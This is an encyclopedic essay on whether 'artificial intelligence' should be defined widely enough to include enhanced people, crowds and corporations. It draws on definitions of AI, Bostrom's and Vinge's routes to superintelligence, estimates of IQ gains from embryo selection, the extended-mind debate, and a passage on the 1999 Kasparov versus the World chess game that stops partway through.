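# Whether to define artificial intelligence broadly enough to include enhanced people, crowds and firms

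## The definitions and the three questions in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems able to do things people associate with intelligence, such as using language, planning and solving problems. People now also use the name for the systems themselves. Most definitions cover only machines, but some writers apply the term, or the related term *superintelligence*, to other thinking things that people have made or altered: people with enhanced brains, crowds, corporations, states and markets. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

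People make corporations by filing documents and hiring staff. A large corporation takes in information about its market, sets its own targets and makes products, such as passenger jets, that no single employee could have designed. It is therefore artificial and solves problems, so it is reasonable to ask why it is not an artificial intelligence.

A *narrow definition* of AI includes only machines, which in practice means computer systems. A *wide definition* includes any intelligence that has been made or deliberately altered, whatever it consists of, so people and organisations can qualify. The narrow definition may well be right, but it needs an argument, because neither "artificial" nor "intelligence" obviously restricts the phrase to computers.

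### Two ambiguous words

"Artificial" most often means made by people. Poole and Mackworth (2023) use this sense in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening pages of a university textbook, and distinguish it from "fake". In their example, a tsunami caused by an earthquake or landslide is natural. One caused by a bomb in the ocean would be artificial but still real, while one in computer graphics is fake. They argue that intelligence can't be faked in this way, because anything that acts intelligently is intelligent. Artificial intelligence would then be real intelligence made by people.

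Taken literally, that sense is too broad, because parents make children. The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, excludes children by defining an artificial being as one that a natural being has "created (not birthed)". Hybrid beings mix natural and artificial properties. Rosenbloom also defines an organisation as a collection of agents that is itself an agent, where an agent is roughly anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Under these definitions, a newly founded company seems to count as an artificial agent, and a person with a brain implant as a hybrid. Rosenbloom's examples of artificial agents are bots, robots and androids.

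"Artificial" can also mean made of machinery, as in "artificial heart", and this is probably what most people hear in "AI". A corporation is not artificial in this sense, since most of its thinking parts are people. The word can also mean simply "not natural", in which case the answer depends on what counts as nature. An ant colony is natural, but a village or a market that nobody planned is harder to classify. Poole and Mackworth do not settle the question. Their list of agents includes "worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies, and countries", but they discuss corporations next to ant colonies under the heading "Natural Intelligence", even though they use "artificial" for what people make. The second edition has the same passage without the separate heading, so this may only be a matter of layout.

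There is still a decent reason to classify a company's intelligence as natural, even though people created the company. Engineers who build a language model make the thing that does the thinking, whereas founders who set up a company make a structure in which people, whose intelligence comes from nature and upbringing, do the thinking. This is probably the best short answer, but it holds only if all the thinking happens inside the employees and none of it in the way the company combines their work. It also gets weaker as companies hand more of the work to software.

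"Intelligence" is no easier to define. Some definitions take humans as the standard. A machine passes the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 if an interrogator who can ask it anything by text cannot tell it from a person. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, similarly define AI as the simulation of behaviour that people usually associate with human intelligence. They also survey current definitions, find little cohesion among them, and attribute the disagreement more to philosophical presuppositions than to evidence. Other definitions require only that an agent act rationally, meaning that it does what suits its goals given what it knows and can do, whether or not a human would do the same.

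The most general version comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). They collected well-known expert definitions of human intelligence and found that they shared three elements: an individual dealing with an outside world, success at some goal, and the capacity to cope with situations the individual could not have anticipated. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, the environment sends the agent observations and a reward, which signals how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. Its internal workings don't matter, so any rule that turns the history so far into a next action counts as an agent, and they mention "even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". A committee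 that votes on which button to push would presumably qualify too.

This definition allows an agent to be made of anything but requires ability across many tasks, so something brilliant at a single task scores poorly. Legg and Hutter also consider whether a library or the internet is intelligent because it holds so much knowledge, and they answer that knowledge is not enough unless the agent can use it effectively. When they turn to AI, they remark that the agent "will of course be a machine", but this restriction comes from the custom of the field, and their account of intelligence does not require it.

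That custom is as old as the phrase. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 working from the conjecture that one can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Their topics included programming computers to use language, networks of simulated neurons and machines that improve themselves, but not firms.

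However, they were naming a field of study. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), an essay on machine consciousness, describes how speakers began using the name for the things the field produced, until they could talk naturally of "an AI" and "several AIs": "A research programme has become a grammatical population." One can ask whether a corporation is "an AI" only in this newer usage. In 1955 one could only have asked whether research on corporations belonged to the project, and it plainly did not. Still, later users need not keep a word's original meaning, as with "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations.

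### Schwitzgebel's search for a definition

In *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) starts from the obvious proposal that an entity is an AI if it is both artificial and intelligent, then checks whether more complicated definitions do any better. His argument uses the fact that a "computer" was originally a person who did arithmetic.

The definition of AI as intelligent *machines*, which he quotes from John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, is either far too broad or leaves "machine" too poorly defined to help. The human body is a machine in one standard sense, and humans are intelligent, so every human would be an AI.

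Another option is to define AI as intelligent *computers*. If a computer is anything that behaves as Turing's account of computation describes, then humans are computers at least some of the time, and some cognitive scientists say the brain is a computer. If a computer is a programmable digital device of the familiar kind, the definition is too narrow because it excludes analog computers, artificial systems that nobody can program, and any future system modelled on biology that might be intelligent without computing.

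A definition widely credited to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook uses neither word and describes AI as the "designing and building" of intelligent agents that perceive and act. (Schwitzgebel says he could not find the sentence in his own copy.) But some artificial systems arise through reproduction and selection inside a computer, and nobody designs or builds them in the ordinary sense. It is also unclear why an intelligence must perceive or act, since one could imagine an AI that only reflects on its own internal states.

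The word "intelligent" is also hard to define. A loose definition would include a flywheel, since it responds to its surroundings by storing and releasing energy to keep a shaft turning smoothly. The rigid if-then programs of the 1960s to 1980s are central examples of AI, but a strict definition would exclude them. Listing examples instead (the early chatbot ELIZA, the chess machine Deep Blue, ChatGPT, delivery robots) works well enough for classifying existing systems, but gives little guidance about robots grown from frog cells or devices that contain living neural tissue.

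So Schwitzgebel ends roughly where he began, defining an AI as anything that is both artificial and intelligent. He understands both words in a moderate sense with vague boundaries, so that they include the standard examples and exclude whatever we ordinarily regard as non-artificial or non-intelligent. He concludes that philosophers who deny that AI could be conscious usually assume digital computers of a late twentieth-century kind, and that future AI may be something else.

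He does not discuss corporations. Most people would agree that a corporation is artificial, but they would probably hesitate over whether it is intelligent or just full of intelligent people. His definition therefore does not settle whether a corporation counts as artificial intelligence. The word "machine" would have settled the question in favour of the narrow side, but he discarded it.

A defender of the narrow definition can still stipulate it. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines AI systems broadly, as artificial systems with functional properties associated with intelligence, and then states that he will assume digital computation on standard chips unless he specifies otherwise. This seems perfectly reasonable, but the restriction is an assumption made for his purposes, so it cannot show that someone with different purposes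 is misusing the term.

### Machines beside other routes to superintelligence

Two influential lists put machines next to people and groups. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He would be surprised, he added, if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen:

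- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge noticed that people who talk about creating superhuman beings usually imagine an AI project. He grouped the networks and the interfaces under another name, *intelligence amplification*, and called it a "contrasting approach". He thought it would be easier, because human beings already embody solutions to the hardest development problems. He also suggested treating a work team joined by good software as a "combination organism". He had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer too, but gave up that hope. One of his reviewers pointed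 out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and Vinge suspected that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. So he was already treating machines and enhanced people as the same general sort of danger, while keeping the name AI for the machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a particular brain into software), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. *SRG 4*, a summary that an online reading group used, covers the last three. Bostrom thinks genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, but he doubts that brain-computer interfaces will lead to superintelligence. Networks and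 organisations are already improving gradually, through better communication, better incentives and less bureaucratic failure, and he considers the internet a candidate for superintelligence. He thinks most of the paths probably end in machine superintelligence anyway.

Bostrom separates these paths from the forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's next summary, describes three. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across very general domains far exceeds that of any present system. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it does best on work that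 can be divided into parts. Bostrom expects that any of these forms could eventually create the others, so given enough time they could all accomplish the same things.

Vinge had drawn part of this distinction earlier. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's experience.

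The collective form matters most for the puzzle because Bostrom once excluded it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, but Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community by name. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but argued that "they are not intellects" and that they are much worse than a single brain at many things. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

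By 2014, a system of many intellects could count as a superintelligence. Today's companies still do not qualify, but the reason is now that a collective superintelligence must far exceed any present system. A company that became enormously more capable without becoming a single mind could meet this later definition, though it would not have met the 1998 one.

Vinge and Bostrom each treat AI as one entry on their lists, and use "superhuman intelligence" or "superintelligence" for the whole list. The AI researcher Pei Wang's notes on *Artificial General Intelligence* likewise list human, artificial, animal, collective and alien intelligence as separate forms. Bostrom can therefore be cited for comparing a corporation to an AI, but not for calling it one.

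### Three questions

Arguments about whether a corporation is an AI tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the term "artificial intelligence" applies to enhanced people, crowds and firms. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, and Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, judge definitions by much the same four criteria, which Chen traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that a proposal to sharpen a vague word is never strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. A good one stays fairly close to existing usage, is exact and simple, and is fruitful, meaning that it lets people state many general laws. His example was "fish", which in everyday use once included whales and seals. Zoologists excluded them, departing somewhat from ordinary usage, because the narrower class was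 more useful to science.

A wide definition of AI instead adds members to the class. This takes it further from ordinary usage and probably makes it less exact, since "deliberately altered" could cover anyone who has been to school. It could make up for this only by being fruitful, which would require a good number of true and useful generalisations that apply to language models, firms and enhanced people but do not apply equally well to dogs.

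Whether comparing companies with AI systems is instructive is a separate question from whether companies are AI. An engineer can learn about streamlining by studying whales and sharks together, however zoologists classify them. Similarly, long experience with managers who do not serve their shareholders might teach us something about AI systems that do not serve their users, even if no company is an AI. A comparison can also hold in some respects and fail in others, while a word either applies or doesn't, though Schwitzgebel would add that its boundaries can be vague.

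Another question is whether AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, should study a given entity. Being an AI is not a sufficient reason, since ELIZA is an AI by almost any definition and containing it does not require a research programme. Resembling a dangerous AI may not be sufficient either. A corporation might be dangerous in ways that an AI is, but society might still do better to leave it to the lawyers and economists who already study corporations. Conversely, someone who would never call an enhanced person an AI could still want the field to study human enhancement, for the reason that made Vinge uneasy.

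### Five properties for comparing the cases

The candidates differ from computers in different places, so it helps to compare all of them in the same respects.

One property is who made the thing. Engineers build a language model, founders set up a company, and doctors might alter a person who already existed. Many markets have no obvious maker. Another property is whether chips, neurons, or people following procedures do the thinking. Under a narrow definition, this property alone determines whether something counts as artificial intelligence.

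It is harder to establish whether the whole has goals. A company may pursue a target that few of its employees care about, while a crowd whose guesses are averaged seems to have no aim of its own. Poole and Mackworth, in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, call an agent with preferences "purposive" and treat the label as a modelling assumption. In their example, it is appropriate to model a dog as having goals for some applications but not others. If they are right, whether a firm has goals depends partly on what one is trying to explain or predict.

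Another question is what the thing does better than a single person. An exercise in the same chapter asks students for five reasons why an organisation is more intelligent than an individual human, right after asking the same about a human and a dog. The answer depends heavily on the task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. The same summary notes that organisations are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target, the company reacts only as fast as the nearby employee. Any extra intelligence Target applies to the theft is in procedures that its managers worked out over months or years.

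The last property is whether anyone can copy the thing, speed it up or rewrite it. Bostrom's list of digital systems' advantages includes components ten million times faster than neurons, easy editing that does no damage, and unlimited duplication. An enhanced person has none of these. A child whose parents selected the embryo for intelligence still takes about twenty years to grow up, and nobody can copy the adult's skills into someone else. A company falls in between. Its managers can rewrite the rulebook overnight and open a second branch modeled on the first, but they have to find and train new staff, and they cannot make them work ten times faster.

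## People made more intelligent by genes, drugs, implants or tools

Vinge's phrase for networks and interfaces, *intelligence amplification*, comes from an idea about as old as the term "artificial intelligence". The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby ended *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by suggesting that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many possible ones. People can amplify selection, because someone who chooses a good procedure can use it to make thousands of further choices. So if intellectual power is mostly the power to select well, people should be able to amplify it, much as an engine amplifies muscle.

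In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people set goals and judge results while computers do the preparatory work. He had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for example by looking things up and plotting graphs. He distinguished this partnership from AI. He expected machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually, and saw the partnership as an interim stage that might last ten years or five hundred.

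In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single system, and attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system. He illustrated the role of tools by showing how tying a brick to a pencil affects handwriting, and wondered how civilisation would have developed if people had never had anything better to write with. Neither he nor Licklider called the amplified person an AI.

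### Choosing among embryos

Unlike tools, which leave the brain more or less as it was, embryo selection would produce a different brain. One can estimate the effect with fairly simple arithmetic. In fertility treatment, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. A company can then read each embryo's DNA and add up thousands of tiny genetic effects into a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

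The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is the product of three numbers:

expected gain = expected best of *n* draws × spread among siblings × accuracy of the predictor

The expected best of *n* draws is how far the highest of *n* random values from a bell curve tends to lie above the average. Its unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Written out, it is

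$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The integral weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and the other *n* − 1 fall below it. Any of the *n* draws could be the winner, hence the *n* in front.

IQ varies less among siblings than in the population, where its standard deviation is 15 points. In their 2014 paper on embryo selection, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 points for siblings. This figure follows from assuming that genes account for half of the variance in IQ (the square of the standard deviation) and that half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, 7.5 was a cautious choice from a range of about 7 to 11.

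Accuracy is the correlation between the predicted and true genetic values. Accuracy equals the square root of the share of genetic variance that the score explains. If a score explains 4.3% of the total variance in IQ, and genes account for half of that total, then the score explains 8.6% of the genetic variance and its accuracy is about 0.29.

The table applies the formula to a perfect predictor and to two realistic levels of accuracy, one from 2019 and one that a company reported in 2026.

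| Embryos | Expected best (standard deviations) | Gain in IQ points, perfect predictor | Gain, score explaining 4.3% of variance | Gain, score explaining 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 15.0 |

When parents select an embryo for intelligence, each extra embryo soon adds little. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, and no couple has 1,000. Better prediction helps more, though a genetic score has to explain four times as much of the variance in intelligence to double the gain.

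The 4.3% figure comes from Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random into imaginary couples, simulated the couples' embryos, and scored each embryo for IQ. The best of ten scored about 3 points above the average embryo, slightly less than the formula gives. With five embryos, the number a typical treatment cycle yields, the gain was about 2.5 points.

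These are averages, and any particular child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues also considered a more optimistic case, where the score explains 15% of the variance in IQ and, combined with information about the parents, captures all the genetic influence on IQ. The best of ten embryos would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125, compared with 73 to 127 for an unselected child. The selected child would still have about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average. They could test the method on real people only for height, in 28 large families with adult children. In most of these families, the child with the top score was not the tallest.

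Prediction has improved since then, though by how much is disputed. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* puts one of the two strongest published scores at about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence. A newer score, described in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, explains 16.4% among unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics presented a model that explains about 19% in a test on roughly 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Nucleus estimates that selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain parents about 7.2 IQ points over the average embryo they could expect without selection. It calculates a gap of 14.3 points between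 the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos.

Nucleus's test on siblings matters because parents choosing between embryos are choosing between siblings. A score can predict well among unrelated people partly because it reflects differences between their families. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* lists several ways this happens. For instance, parents who pass on genes associated with doing well at school may also keep more books at home. One couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help the parents choose between them.

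Even so, 7.2 points is hard to reconcile with *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis that puts the upper bound for ten embryos at about 6 points, even with the best predictor that studies of this kind could produce. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an older and more favourable cost-benefit analysis, puts the bound at 9. Either the sceptical bound is too low or the company's figure is too high, though some of the gap could also come from how each side treats noise in intelligence tests, since a short test understates how well a genetic score predicts the underlying ability. Nobody has yet followed selected children to adulthood to measure the actual gain.

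Professional bodies mostly side with the sceptics. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, even for disease. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) puts selecting nonmedical traits outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 an American advertising regulator found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus plans to appeal.

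Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that most of the data come from people of European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. The scores also depend on the society in which researchers measured the trait. Porneso's example is a score for educational achievement derived from sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about achievement today. This matters for embryo selection, which always applies scores from earlier generations to people who will grow up later. Larger studies of the same kind won't fix either problem.

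A child born through embryo selection may not count as an artificial intelligence even under the wide definition, which requires that someone made or deliberately altered the intelligence. The parents chose an embryo without altering it, and could have had the same child by luck. One could stretch "made" to cover choosing, but then it would also cover choosing an intelligent spouse in order to have intelligent children.

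Gene editing would count as alteration, and arguably so would *iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman and Bostrom also describe. Technicians would select the best embryos, grow stem cells from them into sperm and eggs within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Five rounds at 11.5 points each, which again assumes a perfect predictor, would add up to more than 57 points, but the real total would be smaller because genetic variation would run out. No couple could plausibly have produced the resulting child's genome by chance. The child would also be less closely related to the people raising it, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might put parents off.

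### Drugs and implants

Drugs do much less. Bostrom doubted that they would give large gains, and *SRG 4* notes that several substances looked promising and then dropped out of the research. The most surprising estimate it reports is that creatine, a common sports supplement, could plausibly add 3 IQ points in normal people. Stimulants such as modafinil help tired people stay alert, but their effects on rested people are small and inconsistent.

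The largest reliable gains come from correcting deficiencies. Commenters in the same discussion put the average benefit of treating iodine deficiency at about 3 to 4 IQ points, roughly the gain that parents could expect from using the 2019 polygenic score to choose among ten embryos. Test scores also rose by about 3 points per decade over much of the twentieth century, probably through a mixture of better nutrition, less lead exposure and smaller families. If a deliberate gain of 3 points made someone an artificial intelligence, iodised salt would have turned millions of people into artificial intelligences. A defender of the wide definition could require a much larger gain, or one that takes a person above the normal human range, but no existing drug comes close to producing either.

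Brain implants are a more natural candidate, since they put a machine inside the person. Bostrom doubts their value, first because the surgery carries serious health risks that a healthy person has little reason to accept. An implant would also have to improve on eyes, ears and fingers, which already move information in and out of the brain very well. Anyone with good eyesight can take in a page faster than they can understand it, so the limit is how fast they think, and a faster connection would mostly deliver text they aren't ready for.

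He was also sceptical about "downloading" knowledge from one brain to another. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain represents concepts in its own way, so a pattern of activity that means "inflation" in an economist's brain would mean nothing in someone else's. An implant would have to learn how both brains represent concepts and translate between them, which people already do with language.

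When the reading group met in 2014, its examples of working implants were ones that relieved Parkinson's disease, helped completely paralysed people communicate, and controlled robot arms. The best-known results since then are improvements on these uses. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded attempted speech from a paralysed woman's brain at 62 words per minute, and Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) did the same for a man with motor neurone disease, more slowly but with about 97% of the words correct. These are wonderful results for the patients, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words per minute, so even the faster implant was much slower than normal speech. This fits Bostrom's argument but doesn't prove it, because the researchers were trying to restore speech, not to raise anyone's ability above normal.

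The strongest reply to Bostrom is that an implant could do some of the thinking itself. If a chip ran a powerful AI model and sent only its conclusions to the brain, the slow connection between them would matter less. However, the same model could run on a phone and show its conclusions on the screen, with no surgery. If the phone counts as a tool, it isn't obvious why the person should be classified differently when the model runs on an implant.

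### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar point in *The Extended Mind* (1998) but drew a bolder conclusion. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. In their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

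Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always carries it, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking. He also wrote the entries himself and accepted them at the time, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. Their claim therefore does not cover every reference book that a person reads.

The standard objection comes from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that depending on a tool does not make it part of a mind. A person might be unable to do long division without a pencil, but the pencil does not think. They add that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. A defender of Otto can answer that the argument relied on the notebook playing the same role as memory, not on mere dependence, and that the pencil plays no such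 role. That seems right, but how similar the roles are depends on how closely one compares them. Inga's memories update one another when she learns something new, while Otto's notebook keeps an old address until he crosses it out.

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019) introduced the term *AI extender* for an AI system that is coupled to a person and improves their thinking, but only until the system is taken away. They accept that losing it can leave the person worse off than before they had it, as when a driver who has relied on satellite navigation for years can no longer find the way without it. Taking the system away is a practical test that separates extenders from genes, which can't be removed from a person in this way.

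Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose treating AI as part of the self. They distinguish this from the extended mind, in which an artefact extends a human mind, and from distributed cognition, in which the thinking takes place across a group. In what they call *symbiotic cognition*, a human and an AI form a single unit and constrain each other. The human still sets the goals and makes the value judgments, while the AI finds patterns and combines large amounts of information. Before conscious deliberation begins, the AI may also influence what the person notices, and Gutoreva et al. argue that ordinary oversight can't reach this early stage.

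They conclude that alignment has to come from designing the human and the AI together and cannot come from constraining an external system. They worry about *unstructured delegation*, where people hand over their judgment without noticing. They accept that people have always lost some skills to tools and often gained others. But AI can now explain, weigh and recommend, so someone who delegates all of this may lose the ability to tell when the answer is wrong. Their remedies include requiring AI systems to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

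This is sensible advice for designing an assistant, but it does not require the assistant to be part of anyone's self. Some of the details also weigh against that idea. They suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by how much the decisions of one reveal about the decisions of the other. A person who copied every answer from a chatbot would get a very high score, even though this is the surrender of judgment they fear. They also suggest measuring how far people's answers diverge from the AI's, which would catch this case. Constraining an external system still seems necessary when an AI agent works for hours with nobody watching, because there is then hardly any human-AI pair to regulate.

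A language model also differs from Otto's notebook in who controls it. Nobody else rewrites Otto's notebook, whereas the company behind a language model can change it for all its users at once. If the model were part of each user's self, it would also be part of millions of different selves. These differences don't make the view incoherent, since a self could have a part that somebody else controls, but they make using the model look more like employing an adviser than having a memory.

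When a person thinks with the help of a tool, the artificial intelligence could be the person, the tool or the pair. If the tool is a notebook, only the person and the pair are intelligent, and Engelbart would choose the pair. But he counted language among the means of amplification, so his pair includes every adult who can talk. If the tool is a language model, it already counts as AI under the narrow definition, and "a person using an AI" fully describes the pair. Legg and Hutter's account also allows the pair to be measured as a single agent by what it achieves, regardless of how it works internally. That is useful when a person and a model together can do things that neither could do alone, but measuring the pair's capability gives no reason to call it artificial.

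In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one participant argued that people working with ever better AI would have no upper limit to their intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The response was that the combination would at least not fall below human level in any area, while an AI alone might. That was a good argument in 2014, but it gets weaker with every area in which machines catch up. At some point the person contributes goals and permission but not much intelligence, though they would still matter enormously for safety.

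### Enhancement as a safety strategy

Some people who worry about AI want to enhance humans instead of building it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent machines built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. They also suggest making people more intelligent, so that someone might eventually solve the alignment problem. An enhanced person starts out with a human brain and feelings, and so probably with values other humans can recognise. Nobody knows how to give a machine such values with any confidence.

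Even modest average gains could help more than they appear to, because research depends heavily on exceptional people. If IQ follows a bell curve and selection raises the average without changing the spread, a gain of 3 points would roughly double the proportion of selected children who score above 145, from about 1 in 740, and a gain of 7.2 points would roughly quadruple it. But these children would reach working age around the middle of the century at the earliest, and a few thousand births a year would add only a handful of such people. The strategy therefore depends on the halt, because without one the machines would be built long before these people could work on making them safe.

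Enhanced people might speed up AI development. Building AI is interesting and very well paid, and a cleverer generation would presumably supply cleverer engineers to the companies as well as to their critics. In the 2014 discussion, one participant proposed biological enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk, and another objected that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that a halt would have to bind enhanced engineers like everyone else, but a halt is harder to maintain when more people can break it.

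Enhanced people might also pursue goals of their own. Another participant made this point by adapting an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The participant replaced "machine" with "person" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent person would be the last invention we need to make, provided the person is "docile enough to tell us how to keep them under control".

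The rewritten argument sounds sinister, because we don't normally ask whether a person is docile, and it is weaker than the original. One reply was that even a person far more intelligent than John von Neumann could not be the world's best in every field at once, because there isn't enough time to study them all. Another was that improving people might take more resources than any one person could obtain, however clever. Unless someone found a way to improve adults, each round of improvement would also have to wait for children to grow up, so an intelligence explosion among people would take generations and leave everyone else time to respond. Human values are also a weaker guarantee of good behaviour than they first appear, since dictators have them too and nobody has tested how they hold up in a mind far outside the normal range.

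AI safety researchers therefore have good reason to think about enhancement, both as a strategy and as a risk. They can do so without calling enhanced people AI, and the label could do harm. Developers test AI models without their consent, restrict what they can do, retrain them when they misbehave and delete them when better ones are available. Doing any of this to a person would be a serious crime. If the label kept its usual assumptions about control, it would encourage people to treat some humans as products, and Karavani and colleagues had reason to bring up the history of eugenics in their mostly statistical paper. If the label dropped those assumptions, enhanced people would keep all their rights, but every rule written for AI would need an exception for them.

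That exception would show that being artificial is not in itself a reason to deny anyone rights, which a defender of the wide definition might welcome, but one can say this about machines without reclassifying people. The extended mind has more practical implications for rights. Clark and Chalmers suggested that if tools can be part of a person, then interfering with someone's surroundings is sometimes as serious as interfering with their body. On that view, stealing Otto's notebook would be closer to injuring him than to ordinary theft, and a company that withdrew an AI model from someone who depended on it as Otto depends on his notebook would owe that person more than a refund.

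## Crowds that solve problems together

People can also get more thinking done by working on a problem together, without altering anyone's brain. In a well-known test in 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against a team open to anyone with an internet connection.

### Kasparov versus the World

Kasparov played White against the World Team and moved every other day. At three in the afternoon, New York time, the organisers posted his move with recommendations from four coaches aged 14 to 19. Anyone could vote until nine the next morning, and the team played the move with the most votes (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). The game lasted four months and 62 moves. Microsoft (1999), which hosted it, counted more than 58,000 voters. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, so the average voter voted on about five moves.

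Most voters did no analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimated in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest gathered around an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular, respected analysts. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach and the US women's champion, connected the two groups. She collected ideas from the board and from grandmasters who wrote to her, and she kept a public *analysis tree*, a branching record of possible moves and the best replies, so that people didn't waste time on ideas somebody had already refuted.

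On move 10, Krush proposed a new queen move that she had found while playing around on an old pocket chess set. Kasparov called it "a great move". The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman first suggested the team's move 15. On move 16, another grandmaster, Alexander Khalifman, emailed a correction to one of Krush's evaluations and steered her towards the move the team chose. From move 10 to move 50, the voters followed her recommendation every time.

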